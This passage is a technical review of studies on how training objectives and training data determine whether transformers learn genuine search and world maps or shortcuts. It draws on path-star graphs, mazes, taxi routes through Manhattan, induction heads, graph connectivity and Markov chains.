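Next-token training gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, a practice called teacher-forcing. Given *7 8*, the model can find the next node by looking for the connection that begins with 8, and given *7 8 2*, it can look for the one that begins with 2. An induction circuit can do this kind of copying without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

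The lookup doesn't work for the first step, because several connections begin with 7. If $g$ stands for the graph and the question, the loss on this example is

$$-\log p(8\mid g,7)-\log p(2\mid g,7,8)-\log p(5\mid g,7,8,2)-\log p(6\mid g,7,8,2,5)$$

Once the network has learned the lookup, the last three terms are close to zero and barely affect training. They could have helped the network learn to trace the arm back from the goal, but it can now predict those nodes without doing so.

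That leaves the first term, which does not reward partial progress. To output 8, the network has to make three successive backward lookups (6 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8), and a mistake in any of them makes the result no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that if each of $l$ steps could use any of $C$ candidate operations, learning from this term alone would mean searching about $C^l$ combinations. They acknowledge that the search could be much shorter for a network biased towards repeating one operation, which is all the path-star task requires.

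A network that guesses among $d$ arms is right one time in $d$. Bachmann and Nagarajan found almost exactly this accuracy when they trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same size and shape. The table shows the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer with 36 layers, got entirely correct. Arm lengths include the centre, and in the second row the model had to output only the first node after the centre.

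| Training | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Next-token prediction, path reversed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

A smaller transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, did no better with next-token prediction. To check that the models were using the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. The models then followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, on all graphs except those with twenty arms.

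Unlike SP-H, which was brittle but perfect on familiar grids, the path-star models fail on new graphs from the training distribution itself. The failure shows up in the ordinary test loss, since guessing between two arms gives a loss of 0.69 on every example. The probability of a path is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor would minimise the loss and solve the task, but training doesn't produce one.

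### Training without the correct answer as input

Bachmann and Nagarajan then kept the graphs and the target paths but changed what the model receives while predicting them. In teacherless training, a meaningless token $m$ replaces each earlier node of the answer, and the loss becomes

$$-\log p(8\mid g,m)-\log p(2\mid g,m,m)-\log p(5\mid g,m,m,m)-\log p(6\mid g,m,m,m,m)$$

The forward lookup now has no node to start from. Apart from the goal, the easiest node to work out is 5, which is one backward lookup from 6. Node 2 takes two lookups and node 8 takes three, so learning each node helps the network learn the one before it. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as expected if the network was learning the path backwards.

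With this change alone, GPT-2 Large went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on most of the graphs. The architecture was the same, but the models also received the meaningless tokens during the test, so they produced the path without seeing their own earlier output. This is strong evidence that the objective *can* determine whether a network learns to search.

The result is also fragile. Across three networks and six kinds of graph, teacherless training worked in five of the eighteen combinations. The smaller transformer succeeded only on the graph with two arms of five nodes, and Mamba failed on all six. In most of the failures, the network couldn't even fit its training examples.

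The other two rows of the table help to locate the difficulty. When the model outputs the path from the goal back to the centre, every step is a simple lookup, and next-token prediction works very well. So the loss is harmful only with a particular token order, and one could describe reversing that order as a change to either the objective or the data.

Training GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, a form of loss masking, left it at chance. The easy later nodes therefore don't interfere with learning the first one. Scoring the later nodes helps when predicting them requires part of the search needed to find the first.

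Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to fiction. An author has to plan the resolution of a plot before writing the conflict, but a model that receives the conflict as input can fit the resolution without learning to plan it. They didn't test this idea, but they did test three-digit addition, where teacherless training needed fewer examples than the usual format and writing the digits of the answer in reverse needed fewer still. For addition, the objective affected how fast the network learned more than whether it could learn the task.

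### Learning the same task with next-token prediction

If the training objective were decisive, no change to the data would make next-token prediction work on the path-star task. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, looked for such changes, using two million graphs and usually eleven training runs per setting. A run succeeded if the model got at least 95 per cent of paths right.

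GPT-style transformers, in which each position can use only earlier ones, failed on the original task in every run. They succeeded in all 44 runs, on graphs with two to five arms, when Frydenlund put the question before the graph and shuffled whole arms instead of single connections. But that arrangement allows a much simpler solution. The first connection of an arm is always the same number of tokens before the last, so the network can find the goal and jump back a fixed distance. The change in the data made this algorithm available while the objective stayed the same. The algorithm would fail on arms of any other length.

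When single connections were shuffled, success required a different architecture, an encoder–decoder transformer, whose first half can use the whole graph in both directions. It learned the task by teacher-forcing in 1 of 11 runs with two arms and 3 of 11 with three, but never with four or five. These successes also depended on showing the same graph again with a different goal. Frydenlund had noticed that almost every training graph appeared with only one goal, which let networks fit the first step through accidental associations between node names.

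The best results came from training an encoder-only transformer, which can use every position at once, to fill in randomly hidden nodes of the path. It succeeded in 43 of 44 runs with the repeated graphs and 27 of 44 without them. Both the architecture and the objective changed, so these results don't separate their effects. An otherwise similar network that processed the graph separately from the answer did much worse with the same training, which suggests that a good part of the success came from the architecture.

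In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got GPT-style transformers to learn the task with single connections shuffled. The networks had eight layers and trained on 100 million freshly generated graphs. The question came first in the input, and there were only as many node names as nodes. Even with this setup, ordinary training failed on graphs of just nine nodes. Frydenlund then tried further changes, with five runs for each graph size.

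Some of them changed the training objective or its input. Hiding some of the answer's earlier nodes, or replacing them with random ones, allowed the model to learn the task on small graphs. A loss that required the model to rank all the remaining path nodes in order at every step also achieved this, and it worked better than two other losses that covered several future tokens.

Other changes affected only the examples. In one, the question could name any node on the correct arm instead of always naming the last. If it names 8, the question already contains the first step. If it names 2, finding the first step takes one backward lookup, and if it names 5, it takes two. Networks learn the single lookup from the easy questions and extend it on the harder ones. Training on arms of mixed lengths worked for the same reason. In a third method, networks trained on trees whose branches resemble small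 path-star graphs could then solve ordinary path-star graphs, although networks couldn't learn to do this by training on path-star graphs directly.

In these last three cases, the networks learned the first step even though the forward lookup was still available. Frydenlund concludes that the lookup is not what prevents learning. The original data lack easier versions of the hard choice, and anything that supplies them, such as a new loss or new examples, can help.

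One negative result supports this. In a version of the task where the model had to begin by listing each arm's first node with its last, only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The networks could identify and sort the nodes at either end but couldn't match a first node to the last node on its arm, even though that involves no choice between arms. The hard part seems to be following a chain of shuffled connections, which is a narrower problem than planning.

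Every method became less reliable as the arms grew longer or more numerous. When Frydenlund allowed the question to name any node but otherwise returned to the original conditions, with a fixed dataset, 100 names and the question last, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

So next-token prediction can learn this task, although it is still true that changing the objective can be enough to make a network learn it on fixed data. The path-star results are also a problem for the division-of-labour view, in which the objective alone determines the type of strategy. Changing which nodes the question names makes the network search instead of guess, even though the loss, the scored tokens and the rule for a correct answer stay the same.

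### Larger mazes

*Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reports a similar contrast on a harder task. Its objective, MLM-U, hides a varying share of the tokens and trains the network to fill them in, which often requires predicting several steps at once. An 8-million-parameter transformer trained this way reached 85.5 per cent accuracy on 30-by-30 mazes, while a 15-million-parameter next-token model reached 13.3 per cent. Next-token models did much better when they also learned from records of A*, a standard search algorithm, but the MLM-U model still compared favourably with all those trained on 100,000 mazes.

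Both sides of this comparison used the same collection of mazes, but the next-token models came from earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, so the networks differed in size and perhaps in other details of architecture and training. Size can't explain the gap, because the next-token model was nearly twice as large. A more likely confounder is that networks trained to fill in hidden steps can usually use later positions as well as earlier ones, which Frydenlund found can matter a great deal. Next-token prediction can still work on smaller mazes, since the transformers that Spies and colleagues studied solved most of them.

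### Rooms in which places look alike

The path-star and maze studies compare networks that succeed with networks that fail. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) compares networks that predict equally well, so it bears more directly on why networks with the same fit can use different algorithms.

The experiment used a simulated room of 15 by 20 squares. Each square had one of four colours, and one four-by-four patch appeared twice. The training data were 2,048 random walks of 400 observations each. The model received the colours and the moves, and the loss scored only its prediction of the next colour. Since dozens of squares share each colour, the model has to use the history of the walk to predict well. A plain transformer was right 99 per cent of the time on new walks in the same room.

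Dedieu and colleagues then tested whether it could find a shorter route between two points 300 steps apart on a new walk. For the plain transformer, they generated 100 random continuations from the first point and searched them for one that seemed to reach the second. This found a route shorter than 300 steps in only 29.5 per cent of problems, and those routes were on average nearly 17 times as long as the shortest one.

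Dedieu and colleagues also built a version with a discrete bottleneck, which replaces the transformer's output at each observation with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. The network has to predict the next colour from only that code and the next move. The researchers counted which codes follow which after each move, and used the counts to extract a map that an ordinary shortest-path program could use.

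| Network | What it predicts | Next colour correct | Route improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Next colour | 99.0% | 29.5% |
| With bottleneck | Next colour | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| With bottleneck | Next three colours | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| With bottleneck | Next colour and next code | 98.7% | 99.2% |

The three bottleneck networks had the same data and core architecture, though the added predictions required small extra output networks and somewhat more computation in training. All three predicted the next colour almost equally well. But the map from the first was nearly useless, while the maps from the other two led to the shortest route in almost every problem.

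Suppose two distant squares both have red to the north, blue to the south, and matching colours to the east and west. Predicting one step ahead doesn't require the network to assign them different codes. The extracted map then merges them into one place, and the route-finder produces a route through a shortcut that doesn't exist. Three steps ahead, the surroundings of the two squares usually differ, so a network trained to predict that far has to distinguish them. The alternative objective, which trains each code to predict the next one, has the same effect.

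This is better evidence that the objective matters than anything on the path-star task, because the networks clearly differ in their internal codes even though next-step accuracy can't distinguish the networks. It doesn't show that the objective would be enough without the bottleneck, because the comparison has no plain transformer trained to predict three colours. A separate program found the routes, so the experiment tests whether the codes form a map, not whether a transformer can plan with one.

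Like the Foraging model, the plain transformer learned from random walks by predicting what comes next. It still did poorly at finding routes, so exploratory data evidently don't guarantee that a model can find them. Baumgartner and colleagues probed the Foraging model for coordinates but never asked it for a route, while Dedieu and colleagues tested the plain transformer on routes without probing it for coordinates. The plain transformer may well have represented coordinates, since it is hard to see how it could name the right colour 99 per cent of the time in that room without tracking position in some form.

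The route test was also harsh. Random continuations are a poor way to search a room of 300 squares, even for a model with a perfect map, and the target's colour doesn't show whether the walk has reached it. On Baumgartner and colleagues' grid, which has sixteen uniquely named places, the same kind of search would often find a short route by luck. The Foraging model could therefore pass a test that the plain transformer failed, even with a map no better than the plain transformer's.

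Another experiment is closer to the Foraging model's situation, in which every grid is new. Dedieu and colleagues trained networks on many smaller rooms that shared a layout but differed in colours, then tested them in rooms with unfamiliar colour combinations. Both the plain transformer and the bottleneck network predicted colours almost perfectly in new rooms when trained on more than 5,000 rooms, but neither did with fewer. Even with the most training rooms, the plain transformer was poor at finding routes, while the bottleneck network trained on three-step prediction was nearly perfect.

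This pattern fits the division-of-labour view quite well. More varied data helped both networks cope with new rooms, but didn't give the plain transformer a map it could use for planning. However, the successful network had both a new objective and a bottleneck, so its success can't be attributed to the objective alone.

### Predicting the network's next internal state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, avoid that problem by leaving the transformer's architecture alone. Their method, NextLat, adds two terms to the next-token loss:

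$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_h\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} S\big(h_{t+i},\hat h_{t+i}\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+i})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the transformer's final-layer activations at position $t$. A small extra network takes $h_t$ and the next token and predicts the next position's activations, $\hat h_{t+1}$. It then uses that prediction to predict $\hat h_{t+2}$, and so on up to $k$ steps. The function $S$ measures how far the predictions are from the real activations, which training treats as fixed targets. The last term measures the difference between the token probabilities computed from the predicted activations and those computed from the real ones. The $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

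The extra network has no access to earlier tokens, so any information it needs from them has to be in $h_t$. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the predictions of the next token and the next state are both perfect, $h_t$ contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. But the ablations of the Foraging model suggest that $h_t$ can still come to summarise the history without the extra objective.

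After training, the extra network can be discarded, and the transformer then runs exactly like one trained in the usual way. NextLat needs more parameters and computation during training, so comparing it with ordinary training holds the transformer's architecture constant but not the training compute.

On the path-star task, Teoh and colleagues used Bachmann and Nagarajan's original conditions of 200,000 graphs and 100 node names. NextLat solved close to 100 per cent of graphs at each of the three sizes they tried, the largest of which had seven arms of seven nodes. A plausible explanation is that the extra network has no access to the list of connections, so the activations at the centre have to carry information about the path beyond the first step.

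None of the rival objectives succeeded on all three sizes. One rival, the Belief State Transformer, solved the two smaller sizes but began to fail on the largest. Earlier studies had reported better results for two of the rivals, but they used 50 names and supplied new graphs throughout training. Whether an objective is enough therefore depends partly on the amount of training data.

The results most relevant to robustness come from a simulation of taxi journeys in Manhattan. All the models trained on the same 91 million random routes, making six passes through the data. The multi-token model in the table learned to predict several tokens ahead, but without the extra network that predicts internal states.

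| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole route is valid, new start and destination | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Route is valid despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after different routes to one junction | 65% | 64% | 71% |

In the detour test, Teoh and colleagues replaced the model's preferred turn with a random legal one three times out of four. The three models were indistinguishable on ordinary next turns, but the next-token model failed on 15 per cent of the disrupted journeys and the other two on 5 per cent. All three were trained on the same data, so the difference in robustness comes from the objective or from the extra training computation it involves. Someone who held the division-of-labour view would have looked for the cause in the data.

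NextLat's own advantage is harder to establish here, because the multi-token model did just as well on detours and nearly as well on new routes. Teoh and colleagues also report that NextLat's activations vary along about 53 dimensions, compared with about 160 for the next-token model. But the added loss acts directly on those activations, so this is weaker evidence of a better map than NextLat's behaviour is.

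In the puzzle Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Next-token prediction solved 33.1 per cent of test problems. With one additional step of prediction, the multi-token model solved 39.2 per cent and NextLat 54.8. With eight, they solved 57.3 and 58.7 per cent. Looking further ahead clearly helps, and predicting internal states, as NextLat does, seems to give most of the same benefit with a shorter horizon. Most errors were in the last equation, where a bad early choice had left no valid way to reach the target. As in the path-star problem, the model has to make the decisive choice before its consequences appear.

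Teoh and colleagues also studied stories, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had only speculated about. They trained models on 2.7 million short synthetic stories, then fitted linear probes to the models' activations to predict tokens up to twenty positions ahead. Probes on NextLat's activations predicted distant tokens best, and they predicted the next token as well as probes on the next-token model did. The experiment doesn't test whether NextLat writes better-planned stories.

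On ordinary text, the choice of objective made much less difference. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web pages. The best NextLat model averaged 59.2 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8 for next-token prediction, but was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Multiple-choice benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to detect a change in how a model plans. Another explanation, suggested by Frydenlund's results, is that natural text contains problems of many kinds and lengths, and so may already supply the easier versions of hard choices that the path-star graphs lack.

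## The case that the data decide

If ordinary text contains the easier problems that path-star graphs lack, the choice of training examples may matter more than the choice of loss. Several groups have tested this by training transformers with the same objective on different data. In most of their experiments, the networks that fail on new inputs fit their own training data at least as well as those that succeed.

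### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, the turns between them as compass directions, and an end marker. The map is the same in every example, so a network can store it in its parameters.

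All the models learned by next-token prediction, but Vafa and colleagues generated the training routes in three ways. One set contained the shortest path between each origin and destination. Another contained "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks.

The resulting models perform similarly on the usual tests. The next turn they rate most likely is almost always legal, and a linear probe can usually recover the current intersection from their activations. Vafa and colleagues argue that testing single turns is too easy, and illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without tracking the board.

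They therefore tested longer continuations, counting the model as accepting one if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead have exactly the same legal continuations, and the *compression* score measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* scores use pairs of routes that lead to different situations. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions between the two that are real, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the model makes.

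Vafa and colleagues also devised the detour test that Teoh and colleagues later used, and varied the share of turns replaced at random.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
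| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path model is very brittle. Its training sequences average about 41 tokens, so if detours replace 1 per cent of turns, roughly two-thirds of routes contain no detour. The model completed 69 per cent of routes at that rate, which suggests that a single detour was enough to make most of the other routes fail. Yet without detours, 97 per cent of the routes it produced were the shortest possible.

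The random-walk model had 17 times as many parameters and 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model, so size or data could also explain the difference between them. The noisy-route model helps to rule out these explanations. It was as large as the random-walk model and was trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model, but it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model. The random-walk model still had almost three times as much data as the noisy-route model, though that seems unlikely to account for a difference between 0 and 97 per cent.

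A more serious concern is that the detour test favours the model trained on random walks. A route with many random turns resembles a random walk, so the test is fairly close to that model's training data and far out of distribution for the other two. The result shows that training on varied routes prepares a model for varied routes, but this is weaker than showing that the model has learned a map.

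Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two existing models trained on the board game Othello. When they forced unexpected moves on the models, the one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship games leave out most legal positions because strong players avoid them, just as efficient drivers avoid most routes.

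### Whether the random-walk model has a map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even their best model was far from recovering the street map. When they reconstructed a map from the routes it generated, some streets ran in impossible directions or had to pass over others.

Beckmann and colleagues later examined the activations of a model of the same size trained on the random walks, and found a highly accurate map. They could detect 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They could also make the model act as if the taxi were somewhere else by changing the encoded position. When they moved it to an intersection next to the destination, the model chose the turn from that intersection to the destination in at least one trial for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. In another experiment, they inserted the representation of an intersection and gave the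 model a turn. For 76.6 per cent of streets, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to errors in locating the taxi. The model represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so the representations overlap. After many moves, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for an overlapping one can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. Only 0.1 per cent of the positions in ordinary random walks are both this late and this far from the destination, compared with 5.4 per cent in the routes used to reconstruct the map. When they strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, most of the illegal turns became much less likely.

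The compression score depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the journey is, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model has failed to identify the intersection it has reached. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes ending at the same intersection. The model's activations identified that intersection correctly after both routes in every pair, but the model still failed the compression test on 94 of the pairs. Moving the destination further away reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the shared intersection correctly in 99.8 per cent of cases.

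The low compression scores of the two shortest-path models are thus poor evidence that those models lack a map. Beckmann and colleagues found large differences between maps when they changed the kind of route, which bears more directly on whether the models have one. The detour results don't depend on that question, because they measure only whether the taxi arrives by a legal route.

### How close the taxi study comes to the missing grid condition

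Baumgartner and colleagues did not test next-token prediction on structured walks. The shortest-path taxi model comes close to that condition, because it was trained to predict every turn of an orderly route. It was brittle, while a model trained with the same loss on random walks was robust. This is what one would expect if random walks made the Foraging model robust. The match is only loose, because the taxi routes were efficient rather than Hamiltonian, the prompt named a destination, and the network had only one map to learn.

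*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses next-token prediction throughout and compares several kinds of constrained random walk on a square lattice. For one kind, the quantities that determine the next step vary in two dimensions, and for another they vary in three. In both cases, the activations in the network's last layer closely matched these quantities. So data can change a network's internal geometry even when the loss is fixed. But the last layer has to encode the next-step probabilities for the network to predict well, so the match is weak evidence of how the network computes them.

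Another difficulty is that the routes are also the targets, as on the grid, so changing them changes part of the objective. In the shortest-path data, there is usually one correct turn at a given intersection for a given destination, whereas the random walks spread the probability over all legal turns. A cleaner test would change only which inputs appear in training and keep the correct answer to each input the same.

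### Copying the token after a trigger

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, ran this kind of test on a very simple task. A trigger token appears twice in each sequence, and the network has to output the token that followed its first appearance. In the sequence *x x x t o x x x t*, where *t* is the trigger and each *x* is a random filler token, the answer is *o*.

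In the training sequences, the two runs of filler always have the same length, $\ell$, so two procedures give the right answer. An induction head finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. A positional shortcut copies the token halfway along, whatever it is. The last trigger is at position $T=2\ell+3$ and the answer is always at position $(T+1)/2$, which is position 5 in the example. When the runs have different lengths, as in *x t o x x x x x t*, the answer is at position 3, but the shortcut copies the filler token at position 5.

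Using many different values of $\ell$ doesn't make the shortcut wrong, because the halfway rule works for all of them. Both procedures still fit the training data perfectly, but the variety changes how strongly early training favours each one.

The network begins by attending equally to all $T$ positions, so a longer sequence gives each position a smaller share and has a weaker effect on what the network learns to attend to. The size of the effect is roughly proportional to $1/\ell$. For the shortcut, the network has to learn a separate link for every length. A link from position 9 to position 5 is useless when the last trigger is at position 11. But "attend to the token after the trigger" is the same rule at every length, so all the sequences strengthen it. Kawata and colleagues compare the strongest positional link with the combined effect of all lengths in what they call the max-sum ratio:

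$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the fraction of training sequences with filler length $\ell$. $R$ is 1 if every sequence has the same length, and it falls as the data become more diverse.

Suppose that $\ell$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The values of $q_\ell$ cancel out, and

$$R=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16}\approx 0.41$$

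For lengths from 10 to 15, which is a range of the same width,

$$R=\frac{1/10}{\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{11}+\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{13}+\tfrac1{14}+\tfrac1{15}}\approx 0.20$$

The ratio is half as large because $1/\ell$ varies much less among the longer lengths, so no single positional link dominates.

The number of possible trigger tokens, $N_{\text{trg}}$, also affects what the network learns. Each sequence strengthens the induction rule only for the trigger it contains, so when there are more triggers, fewer sequences strengthen the rule for each one. Kawata and colleagues prove that there are two thresholds, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, both proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. If $R<\epsilon_1$, the trained network copies correctly for every pair of filler lengths that fits within the maximum sequence length. If $R>\epsilon_2$, it fails for some of those pairs. The theorem does not cover values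 of $R$ between the thresholds.

Adding longer sequences can therefore be far more efficient than widening the range. With equally likely lengths, bringing $R$ down to 0.1 takes more than 12,000 different lengths if they start at 1, but only 17 if they start at 10. Longer sequences take more compute, however, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. The distribution that meets the theorem's condition with the least compute makes the frequency of each length from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$ proportional to that length, so that all the positional links are equally weak.

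The proof relies on a heavily simplified network and training procedure. The transformer has one layer, and its input at each position already includes the identity of the previous token. An ordinary transformer needs an earlier layer to supply this, so the proof covers only half of how an induction head forms. Training starts from zero and takes only one large step for each of the two weight matrices. The loss scores only the final token. Each position has its own code, which makes positional links easy to form. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts would arise with relative position codes.

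Their experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on these simplifications, apart from the final-token task itself. They trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, adjusting all its parameters together over many steps. As they widened the range of lengths, accuracy on unequal runs of filler rose and errors from copying the halfway token became rarer, though more gradually than in the simplified network.

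A similar positional shortcut may well explain why SP-H failed at unfamiliar walk lengths.

### Graphs that are too large for the network

Harder data can also make a network worse. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* studies a task in which the network receives a table of the direct connections in a graph and must output whether a path joins each pair of nodes. As in the copying task, a given input always has the same correct answer.

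The main theoretical result is that a transformer with $L$ layers can solve this task for every graph with a diameter of at most $3^L$, where the diameter is the greatest number of steps on a shortest path between two connected nodes. The limit is a power of 3 because each layer can triple the distance that a node's information covers. Suppose each node begins with a list of itself and its neighbours. In the first layer, a node can attend to any node whose list overlaps with its own, which may be up to two steps away. It then copies that node's list, which extends one step further, so its new list reaches three steps. In the next layer, lists overlap at distances of up to six, and copying extends the reach to nine. If $A$ is the table of connections with ones on the diagonal, the network computes powers of $A$ up to $A^{3^L}$, whose entries count the walks between each pair of nodes.

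The proof uses a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the earlier ones. The matching upper limit, that no such network can handle every graph with a diameter of $3^L+1$, also assumes that no weight is negative. The researchers didn't impose that condition in their experiments, but they found the same limits. Two-layer networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to a distance of 9, and three-layer networks were equally reliable up to 27.

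A network can also use a heuristic based on node degree, the number of connections a node has. It predicts that a path joins two nodes if both have many connections. This often works on random graphs, where well-connected nodes tend to belong to the same large group. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups, each with all its members connected to one another, because every node has a high degree but no path joins the groups.

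The loss used in the proof shows why distant pairs encourage this heuristic. Let $z\ge 0$ be the network's score for a pair, which it converts into a probability of connection of $1-e^{-\alpha z}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log(1-e^{-\alpha z})\ \text{ if a path exists,}\qquad \alpha z\ \text{ if none exists.}$$

When two nodes are connected but more than $3^L$ steps apart, the path-finding algorithm gives them a score $z$ of 0, and the loss grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0. The network can reduce this loss only by using the degree heuristic. When two nodes are not connected, the algorithm correctly gives them a score of 0, which adds no loss, but the heuristic may give them a positive score, which increases the loss.

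The training data can strengthen or weaken the heuristic. Early on, both the heuristic and the algorithm grow because both help with pairs that are close together. Once the network has learned those pairs, disconnected graphs weaken the heuristic, and connected graphs beyond the limit strengthen it. If nearly all the training graphs are within the limit, the weakening effect is larger and the network keeps only the algorithm.

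The researchers tested this by restricting the training data. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new random graphs but got almost none right when the graphs consisted of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in such a chain has nine steps, which a two-layer network should be able to handle. When the researchers trained the same architecture without graphs of diameter above nine, it generalised to the chains. It also did better on graphs made of two separate, fully connected groups of nodes.

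Training worked best when the limit on graph diameter was close to the network's capacity. One-layer networks can handle a diameter of three. They could not handle longer chains when trained only on graphs with a diameter of up to two, and they had difficulty learning the algorithm at all when the limit was four. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

This is compatible with Frydenlund's path-star result, although the two look like opposites. Adding easy cases lets a network build up the right procedure, and removing impossible ones stops training from rewarding a different one. In both results, which cases are too hard depends on the network, so the data determine what it learns only once the architecture is fixed. For example, a graph with a diameter of 20 would encourage the heuristic in a two-layer transformer and the algorithm in a three-layer one.

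### Memorising or inferring a Markov chain

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tracked which algorithm a model used throughout training. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from $K$ ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. $K$ measures the diversity of the data.

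Suppose a sequence reads *A B A B A C A B A*. Counting what has followed *A* so far gives *B* a probability of 75 per cent and *C* 25 per cent. Counting how often each state occurs is much worse, because it makes *A* the most likely next state even though *A* has never followed itself. A network could also recognise which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence, and then use the probabilities stored in its parameters for that chain. This is more accurate after a short sequence, but it works only for chains in the training set.

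Gibson and colleagues found four phases, which correspond to these possibilities:

| Phase | What the network measures in the sequence | Where its predictions come from | Chains outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | How often each state occurs | The sequence | Handles them crudely |
| G₂ | Which states follow which | The sequence | Handles them well |
| M₁ | How often each state occurs | A stored chain | Fails |
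| M₂ | Which states follow which | A stored chain | Fails |

All the networks began in G₁. Those with fewer than about 94 chains moved to M₁ and then gradually to M₂, while those with more switched abruptly to G₂. Most networks near this first threshold, $K_1^*$, either developed G₂ fairly early or never did.

The phases use different circuits. In G₂, the network has an induction head. The first layer records the previous state at each position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. In M₂, the second layer instead averages information about all the neighbouring pairs in the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues copied the summary from a sequence produced by one chain into a sequence produced by another, the network's predictions switched to the first chain's probabilities. The number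 of training chains therefore affects which mechanism the network uses, as well as how accurately the network uses it.

The threshold $K_1^*$ depends on how quickly the induction head forms relative to memorisation. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, and the other then receives less training. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the two speeds. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled $K_1^*$, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold. A Bayesian account would instead explain such transitions as a tradeoff between how well each strategy fits the data and how complex it is.

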